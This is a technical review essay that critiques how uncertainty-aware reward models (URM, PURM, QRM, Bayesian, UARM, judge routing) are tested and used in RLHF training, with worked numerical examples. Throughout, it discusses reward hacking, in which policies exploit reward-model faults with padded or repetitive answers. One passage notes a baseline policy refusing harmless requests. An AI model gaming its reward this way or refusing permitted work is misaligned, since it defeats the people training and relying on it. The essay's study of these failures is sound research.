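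This is an easy test. URM had already trained on the familiar responses, and they were chosen for their consistent ratings, which makes a narrow spread more likely. The unfamiliar answers are bare numbers, so any measure sensitive to short or numerical text could separate the two groups. Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing disagreement-based selection with controls matched for length and reward. A similar control here would be short numerical answers to familiar questions, such as the number of days in a leap year.

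The test also doesn't measure errors. The paper lists three of the multiplication questions with their answers, all correct, including 713 × 4,104 = 2,926,152. People who check that answer won't disagree about it, so URM's wide spread can't be purely aleatoric, although Lou and colleagues describe it that way. The spread may still be useful as a general warning, but a developer couldn't use it to tell whether a response is divisive or unfamiliar.

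The URM paper also reports a more demanding test, which takes 2,000 held-out prompts and discards responses whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Accuracy was higher on the remaining responses, whether uncertainty was measured by URM's predicted variance or by the gaps between URME's members. This links uncertainty to ranking errors, but the paper doesn't compare this filter with discarding the pairs with the smallest reward margins, so we can't tell whether the extra outputs were needed.

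Both tests used the maximum-likelihood version of URM, not the regression version that scored best on RewardBench.

### PURM and the reversed labels

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* tests aleatoric uncertainty by reversing different shares of the training labels. The researchers averaged PURM's uncertainty measure, the overlap between responses' reward distributions, over each dataset. The average rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the labels increasingly agreed on the reversed preference. The Bradley-Terry ensemble and BRME didn't show this pattern.

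The pattern is correct, but a scalar model could produce it too. Suppose the original labels are perfectly predictable and we reverse a share q of them. The best Bradley-Terry margin is then log((1 − q)/q). If we give every reward the same made-up standard deviation of 1, the overlap between the two responses in a pair is:

| Labels reversed | Best margin | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
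| 30% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | −0.85 | 0.91 |
| 90% | −2.20 | 0.55 |

Here the overlap rises and falls only because the mean rewards move closer together and then further apart, so the experiment doesn't show that PURM learned anything about spread from the noisy labels. Comparing PURM's predicted spread with an ensemble's disagreement also isn't very informative, because that disagreement mainly estimates epistemic uncertainty. The researchers reversed labels at random and averaged the results, so the test can't show whether PURM identifies contested responses.

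### PURM on five unfamiliar datasets

The researchers compared epistemic uncertainty on the chat section of RewardBench with that on five other datasets: two on mathematics, one on legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's average uncertainty was lower on chat than on the other five, while the ensemble and BRME gave similar values on all six.

This is a better test than the multiplication questions, because the unfamiliar data is more varied and the familiar data isn't from the training set. But the researchers calculated the overlap among responses within each dataset, so the result depends on how much the responses differ in quality. RewardBench's chat section pairs good answers with clearly weaker ones, which should spread out the rewards and reduce the overlap. A dataset of equally good answers would have a high overlap even if the model judged them all correctly.

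The PURM paper also doesn't report how often the model was wrong on the five datasets. It may not have been wrong more often on mathematics, since on RewardBench it correctly ranked 96.3% of the reasoning pairs, which include mathematics, and 96.4% of the chat pairs.

Hard chat would be a much better test, because PURM got only 50.2% of those pairs right. The paper doesn't compare PURM's uncertainty on hard and easy chat, but it reports the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct response, which was 1.02 for PURM and 1.04 for the Bradley-Terry model. Predicting 50% for every pair would have given 0.69, so both models were badly overconfident in the category where they made the most mistakes.

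PURM's figure may not use its spread, since the paper says this part of the evaluation does not involve uncertainty. Including the spread would move the probabilities towards 50% and might reduce the overconfidence. Calculating the figure with and without the spread would show whether the spread contains information about errors.

### Extreme rewards count as certain

The more basic problem with the overlap measure is that it assigns low uncertainty to unusual rewards, which can greatly distort a penalised reward. Suppose every other response so far has a mean reward of 0 and all the standard deviations are 1. The overlap for a new response with mean reward d is then exp(−d²/8). The last column below shows the reward minus 10 times the overlap, because PURM's policy training used a penalty weight of 10.

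| Mean reward | Overlap | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.14 | −5.4 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −4.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.6 |

The response with a reward of 4 gets almost no penalty, so its lead over a typical response grows from 4 points to 12.6. Even the response with a reward of −4 ends up with a higher score than a typical one. The effect is weaker if the other rewards vary, but responses far from the rest still get the smallest penalties.

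A wider spread doesn't necessarily increase the measured uncertainty either. If a new response has the same mean as the others but a standard deviation of 3, its overlap with them is only 0.77, so it counts as more certain than a typical response even though the model's prediction for it is much less precise.

The paper's defence is that a reward far from all the others has a clear rank. This is reasonable if the predicted distribution is right, but in reward hacking the predicted mean is wrong. A padded answer with a predicted mean of 4 is clearly, but wrongly, ranked first.

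### What a warning of reward hacking would need

According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), subtracting an uncertainty estimate protects best-of-N sampling when the estimate is small for responses typical of the policy and large for atypical ones, so that the penalised reward doesn't exceed the true reward. PURM's overlap often does the reverse, since it is largest for typical rewards. It also wouldn't flag a response with an unusual style but an ordinary reward.

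During policy training, PURM compares each new response with up to a million recent ones. Suppose 10% of the stored responses exploit a fault in the reward model and have a mean reward of 4, while the rest have a mean of 0. If all the reward distributions have a standard deviation of 1, the average overlap with the stored responses is 0.22 for a new exploiting response and 0.91 for an ordinary one, so the exploiting response gets the smaller penalty. This continues until exploiting responses make up half of those stored, by which time the policy has already learned the exploit.

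Using the predicted standard deviation would avoid this problem, but only if the standard deviation is large where the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes this condition, in the form that some function of the uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. The assumption can fail when all the training data share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

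Testing on unfamiliar subjects and languages is a poor substitute for testing on the responses that policies produce under optimisation, which may be ordinary English with too many lists or too much repetition. A direct test would be to draw many responses from a policy, keep the ones the distributional model scores highest, and have people or a gold reward model score them again. If the uncertainty is useful against reward hacking, it should be highest for the responses whose rewards were most inflated. Neither the URM paper nor the PURM paper reports this test.

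## Does reward uncertainty produce better-trained language models?

Reward uncertainty may produce better-trained language models, but the evidence is thin. Policies trained with uncertainty-aware rewards mostly beat policies trained without them in tests run by the methods' developers. Few of those tests include the controls needed to show whether the uncertainty caused the improvement, and the papers behind some of the newest methods report no language-model training.

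### Five ways to use a spread in training

Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models scores a response. Eight members give it 2 and two give it −2, so the mean is 1.2 and the variance (dividing by nine) is 2.84. A developer has five main options:

- Subtract a penalty. The reward becomes the mean minus λ times a measure of uncertainty. With the variance as the measure and λ = 0.5, it falls from 1.2 to −0.22.
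- Filter. The developer discards the response, or any preference pair that contains it, if the uncertainty is above a limit.
- Aim at the lower tail. The reward is a low quantile, or an average that counts low scores more heavily. Here the 10th percentile is −2 and the 30th is 2, so the choice of percentile matters a lot.
- Reweight. The response keeps its reward, but the policy learns less from it.
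- Route. A slower, stronger judge evaluates the response instead.

Penalizing uncertainty or using a low quantile as the reward lowers the score of responses whose reward is uncertain, so the policy learns to avoid them. Filtering and reweighting only limit how much the policy learns from those responses. For example, if the policy already writes padded answers, filtering them out won't teach it to stop.

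### How large the penalty should be

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty from the KL-penalised objective. They imagine an adversary who replaces the predicted reward distribution p with a more pessimistic one, Q, but has to pay β for each unit of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

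The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one:

Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The logarithm of Q(r)/p(r) is −r/β − log Z. Averaging this over Q and multiplying by β gives a cost of −E_Q[r] − β · log Z. The two E_Q[r] terms then cancel, which leaves:

effective reward = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can make any change, and the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the formula gives exactly μ − s²/(2β). The mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rules that Coste and colleagues tested on ensembles are therefore special cases or approximations of this formula, and λ in the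 variance penalty should be 1/(2β).

The table applies the exact formula and the normal one to the ten scores above.

| β | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.91 |
| 0.05 | −1.92 | −27.2 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the share of −2 scores from 20% to 93%. The average falls to −1.73, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 gives a total of −0.46. At β = 0.2, the normal-distribution formula gives a reward far below the lowest of the ten scores, which no reweighting of them could produce.

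Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate much about a distribution's shape beyond its variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. The exact formula seems safer when β is small, since its result can never fall below the lowest score.

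Small values of β are common in practice. Malik and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.05 in their main PPO runs, which would make λ equal to 10. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent developers leave out the KL penalty entirely. Under the formula, they would then have to use the worst case. Hahami and colleagues avoid this by allowing the adversary to have a different β from the policy, but that brings back the free parameter that the theory was meant to remove.

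The derivation also doesn't prove that pessimism is right. The same paper gives a Bayesian version in which the probability that a response is "optimal" grows with exp(r/β). This flips the signs, so the effective reward is β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]. For the ten scores at β = 1, this is 1.78, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. A third approach, averaging the ordinary RLHF objective over the reward distribution, gives the plain mean because the objective is linear in the reward.

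The pessimism therefore comes entirely from assuming an adversary. That assumption is sensible for reward hacking, since optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. But as with any ensemble penalty, the formula can't correct errors that all the members share. It also needs the rewards to have a common zero point for each prompt. The paper is purely theoretical, so whether this penalty beats a tuned one is an open question.

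### PURM's penalty in PPO

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) has the most informative policy experiment. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on HH-RLHF prompts, using PURM and several other reward models. GPT-4o-mini compared each policy's answers to the test prompts with GPT-4o's answers, presenting each pair in random order. The table shows each policy's best win rate and when it occurred.

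| Reward model | Training step | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | – | 14.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| RRM (Bradley-Terry with augmented data) | 576 | 49.2% |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble of five, worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble of five, variance-penalised | 896 | 47.8% |
| BRME | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

With each policy compared at its peak, PURM beats the Bradley-Terry model by 5.6 points and the best ensemble by 4.4, and the policy trained with it keeps improving for longer. Comparing peaks favors the baselines because it is equivalent to perfectly timed early stopping, so PURM's lead isn't just due to the other policies training for too long.

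The researchers also trained a policy with PURM's mean reward and no penalty. It performed about as well as the Bradley-Terry policy, so the gain must come from the penalty, not from PURM's slightly better ranking accuracy. Training became unstable with a penalty weight of 50 instead of 10.

It isn't clear that PURM's penalty works by measuring uncertainty. The penalty uses the overlap between reward distributions, which tends to be smallest for unusual rewards, so it widens the gap between ordinary responses and the highest-scoring ones. When the researchers penalised the predicted standard deviation instead, the policy did worse. This casts doubt on the claim that PURM's learned spread prevents reward hacking, because the standard deviation measures that spread more directly.

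A developer could check this by giving every Bradley-Terry reward the same made-up standard deviation and applying the same overlap penalty. The penalty would then depend only on how each reward compares with the others, not on any learned uncertainty. If the policy still reached about 55%, the gain would come from reshaping the reward.

The baselines also got less tuning. The researchers tried several penalty weights for PURM but fixed the ensemble's at 0.5, a value from earlier work. PURM's weight of 10 seems to have been the best on the same test prompts used for the headline result, which favours PURM a little. The table also has no error bars. If each policy's best win rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8, and PURM's lead over Bradley-Terry is only twice that.

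A 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 14.6% to more than 50% after training, but it probably didn't become a better assistant than GPT-4o. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may favour some feature of the trained policy's style, and part of PURM's lead could come from matching that preference more closely. But the paper also gives two examples in which the Bradley-Terry policy refused harmless requests and the PURM policy answered them. That would be a real improvement if it is typical, which could be checked by counting refusals across the test set.

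BRME also predicts uncertainty, but the policy trained with it finished 8.4 points below the one trained with a Bradley-Terry model, so adding uncertainty to a reward model can evidently make the policy worse.

### URM's threshold and filter

During PPO training, Lou and colleagues penalised a response only if the uncertainty of its reward exceeded a threshold. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained policy's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, presenting each pair in both orders. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Without the penalty, the policy won 60.2% of the time. They report significant gains with thresholds of 10, 30 and 50, the largest at 50, but show these gains only in a chart.

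The threshold of 50 is puzzlingly high. URM's uncertainty is the sum of the predicted variances of five attributes, each rated from 0 to 4. The variance of a rating on that scale can't exceed 4, so realistic predictions can't sum to more than 20. If the threshold uses the same scale, it penalised only responses for which URM predicted an impossibly large total variance. That could still be useful for catching faulty predictions, but it has little to do with how much people disagree.

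This experiment isolates the penalty's effect by comparing URM with and without it. It doesn't show that URM is better than a scalar model, because the paper reports no PPO run with one. The best of three thresholds was also chosen using the final evaluation.

Their other experiment used iterative DPO. In each round, the policy wrote several responses to 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them to make preference pairs, and the policy trained on those pairs. The policy did badly and even degenerated when it trained on all of URM's pairs, but with only the less uncertain half, it beat a policy trained with the recommended reward model, which its developers had trained to match the starting policy closely.

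Filtering rescued a failing run, but it also halved the amount of training, since half as many pairs means half as many updates at the same batch size and number of passes. If the full run degenerated because it made too many updates on faulty rewards, keeping a random half of the pairs might have helped too. A scalar model could also filter the pairs by keeping those with the largest margins. Without these two controls, it's hard to say how much URM's variances contributed to the rescue.

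Lou and colleagues also used URM and its ensemble, URME, for best-of-N sampling with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The win rate against reference answers rose with N. This shows that URM's rewards are useful for selection, as any decent reward model's would be, but it doesn't show whether modeling uncertainty helps.

### Training for the lower tail

Dorka tests a risk-averse objective with QRM, the quantile model. The reward for a response is the average over its predicted distribution of:

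utility = −exp(−λr)

This function is steep for low rewards and nearly flat for high ones, so a chance of a very bad reward lowers the average utility a lot. When λ = 1/β, the average utility ranks responses in the same order as the effective reward of Hahami and colleagues, because it equals −exp(−λ · effective reward).

The effective reward and the utility train policies differently, though, because the gaps between responses differ. At λ = 1, a response certain to score 2, the divided response from the start of this section, and a response certain to score −2 have effective rewards of 2, −0.46 and −2, but utilities of −0.14, −1.59 and −7.39. Training on the utility therefore pushes the policy mostly to avoid the worst response, and much less to move from the divided one to the good one.

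Dorka trained two policies from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on HH-RLHF prompts, one with this risk-averse utility and one with QRM's mean. Both used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The two policies had similar mean rewards, but the risk-averse policy had higher predicted quantiles between the 5th and 25th percentiles.

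The paper concludes that the risk-averse policy gives fewer extremely poor responses. But QRM supplied the training reward and also produced all of the scores behind this conclusion. The scores show that training raised QRM's low quantiles, as intended, but they would look just as good if the policy had learned to exploit a fault in QRM.

The quantiles describe the predicted spread of ratings for each response, averaged over many responses, so they also don't measure how often the model produces terrible ones. Suppose nine out of ten responses have a 5th percentile of 0.3 and one terrible response has 0. If training raises the nine to 0.4 and leaves the terrible one at 0, the average rises from 0.27 to 0.36, but there are as many terrible responses as before. A person or an outside judge would have to count the bad responses to find out whether there are fewer.

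The earlier jailbreak experiment with Distributional Preference Learning is better evidence that low quantiles can help, because it checked the rewards against responses known to be harmful. However, it did not train a policy.

### A Bayesian model whose averages don't add up

Duan and colleagues report the largest gains. They used their Bayesian non-negative reward model to train two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts, then tested the policies on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. According to the paper, the average score rose by 12.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 6.6 points for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model from the OpenRLHF project.

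These gains are overstated because the averages printed for the starting policies and all the baselines are lower than the actual averages of their eight scores, while those printed for the Bayesian model are correct. The table gives both the printed and the correct averages. The baseline labelled SK is probably the Skywork reward model.

| Reward model used in PPO | Llama 3.1, printed | Llama 3.1, recalculated | OpenRLHF, printed | OpenRLHF, recalculated |
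|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| SK | 63.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| Best baseline | 63.9 | 68.6 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.3 | 62.3 |

For the OpenRLHF policy, the gain shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.2, and four of the five baselines do better than the Bayesian model.

For Llama 3.1, a gain of 7.5 points remains, but two benchmarks account for 94% of it, and the average gain on the other six is 0.6 points. The score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose from 32.6 to 72.0, and on the reading test RACE it rose from 66.5 to 83.3. The policy probably began to give answers in a form that the scoring program accepts, since PPO on general prompts is unlikely to have taught it that many facts.

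The paper also directly compares the trained policy with the untuned Llama 3.1. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy in 50% of cases and the untuned one in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs. One preferred the trained policy by 25 to 10, which is unlikely to be chance, and the other by 26 to 21, which could easily be chance. PPO therefore probably improved the policy, but without the same comparison for a policy trained on a scalar reward, we can't attribute the improvement to the Bayesian model.

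Their best-of-N test is more relevant because it includes a scalar baseline. With proxies built on small Gemma models, the gold score fell at high KL divergence for the Bradley-Terry model but kept rising along with the proxy score for the Bayesian one. This is evidence for the whole design, including its sparse factors, more than for its uncertainty estimates. The description of the PPO runs includes no mention of an uncertainty penalty.

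### Reweighting and discounting

Pan and colleagues propose using UARM's intervals to change the advantages in GRPO. In their example, four responses to a request for a brief tip include a good one with a reward of 8 and a long, repetitive one with a reward of 20. The mean reward of the four is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66.

UARM treats the width of each interval as noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate how much of the variation is real, which it calls the signal variance. The new advantage is:

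advantage = [signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)] · (r − mean) / √(signal variance)

Suppose the repetitive response has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, so the signal variance is about 18. The repetitive response's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40, as intended. But the good response's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, so training pushes the policy away from it more strongly. This happens because the formula still uses the ordinary mean, which the faulty reward of 20 has pulled above the good response's reward of 8. A mean that gave less weight to uncertain rewards would fix the problem.

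The formula also seems to overstate the noise. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645. This doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated variance. If the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the group's rewards, the signal variance drops to almost zero and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

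Training a policy would show whether these faults matter. The abstract says UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the experiments test only reward prediction. The paper leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* divides instead of subtracting:

score = estimated value / (1 + λ · (a · model uncertainty + b · annotator disagreement))

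The weights a and b set how much each kind of uncertainty counts. The paper tests the method on simulated robots and on small grids, where an agent can collect misleading rewards from trap squares. On the largest grid, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 in the last 100 episodes. The agent's mean reward was only 1.2, though reaching the goal is worth 10, so it may have avoided the traps without reliably completing the task. The annotators were simulated, and the experiments included no language models.

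Division would also cause trouble with Bradley-Terry rewards because its effect depends on where zero is. If uncertainty doubles the denominator, a score of 4 falls to 2 but a score of −4 rises to −2, so uncertainty would make bad responses look better. The paper's guarantee covers only values of zero or more, and a Bradley-Terry reward can be negative simply because its additive constant is arbitrary.

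### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

Routing uses a reward model's uncertainty to decide when to pay for a stronger LLM judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a fast model that reads two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards. They argue that the uncertainty of a single Bradley-Terry reward is ill-defined because the reward includes an arbitrary constant, which cancels out in the difference.

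The model's last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty u that is close to 1 for response pairs like those in the training data and grows for unfamiliar ones. The model divides its predicted difference by u, so a difference of 2 gives a preference probability of 88% when u is 1 and 73% when u is 2. If u is above a threshold, a reasoning judge compares the two responses instead. The researchers use u to decide when to call the judge, rather than how close the predicted preference is to 50%, because a judge can't help much with pairs on which people disagree.

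The policy then learns from the average difference between each response and the others in its group. If the fast model puts response A ahead of B by 2 and ahead of C by 1, A's advantage is the average, 1.5. If A and B are an uncertain pair and the judge's verdict counts as −2, A's advantage becomes −0.5. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so if a fifth of them are uncertain, the judge compares about six pairs instead of 28.

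Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. Routing by uncertainty gave higher accuracy on reward-model benchmarks and better policies. The URM filtering experiment lacks this kind of control, which makes routing the best-supported use of uncertainty here. Routing also tolerates errors in the uncertainty estimate better than a penalty does, because flagging the wrong pair only wastes one call to the judge, while a misplaced penalty trains the policy on a wrong reward.

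Routing helps only if the judge is more accurate than the reward model on the pairs sent to it. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the judge DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%, far above Skywork's 2024 reward model but below Skywork-Reward-V2. A developer starting with Skywork-Reward-V2 would therefore need a stronger judge. Results from this method also don't show that predicting a distribution for each response helps, because the fast model only scores pairs.

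### Equal tuning and independent tests

Developers using a scalar reward model can limit reward hacking by strengthening the KL penalty, stopping training early, or reshaping the reward so that very high scores bring little extra benefit. Early stopping requires no extra training, and the other two need only a few more runs. An uncertainty penalty is worth adding only if it works better than these methods after equal tuning.

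Coste and colleagues came closest to such a test by trying several KL weights with both single models and ensembles. The tests of distributional models are weaker on this point. The main text of *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* doesn't say whether the researchers tuned the KL weight for each reward model. They took part of their set-up from a paper on reward shaping but didn't include reward shaping as a baseline. Lou and colleagues used their training software's default settings and tuned only the uncertainty threshold.

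Most of the favourable results also come from the developers of the method being tested. The PURM experiment provides an independent test of older methods, with discouraging results. The three ensembles' peaks ranged from 2.1 points below a single Bradley-Terry model's to 1.2 points above it, although the ensembles peaked later. They were baselines for a competing method, so they may not have had the best settings. *RewardUQ* proposes no method of its own, but it includes no policy training, so it can't show whether any of the estimators improves a policy.

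The policies in the PURM, URM, QRM and Bayesian experiments were also small, and most of the reward models were built on Llama models from 2024. A stronger policy might find faults in a reward model faster, which would make good uncertainty estimates more valuable. Better preference data might instead remove many of those faults, as it removed much of the style bias in Skywork's models, and so make uncertainty estimates less useful.
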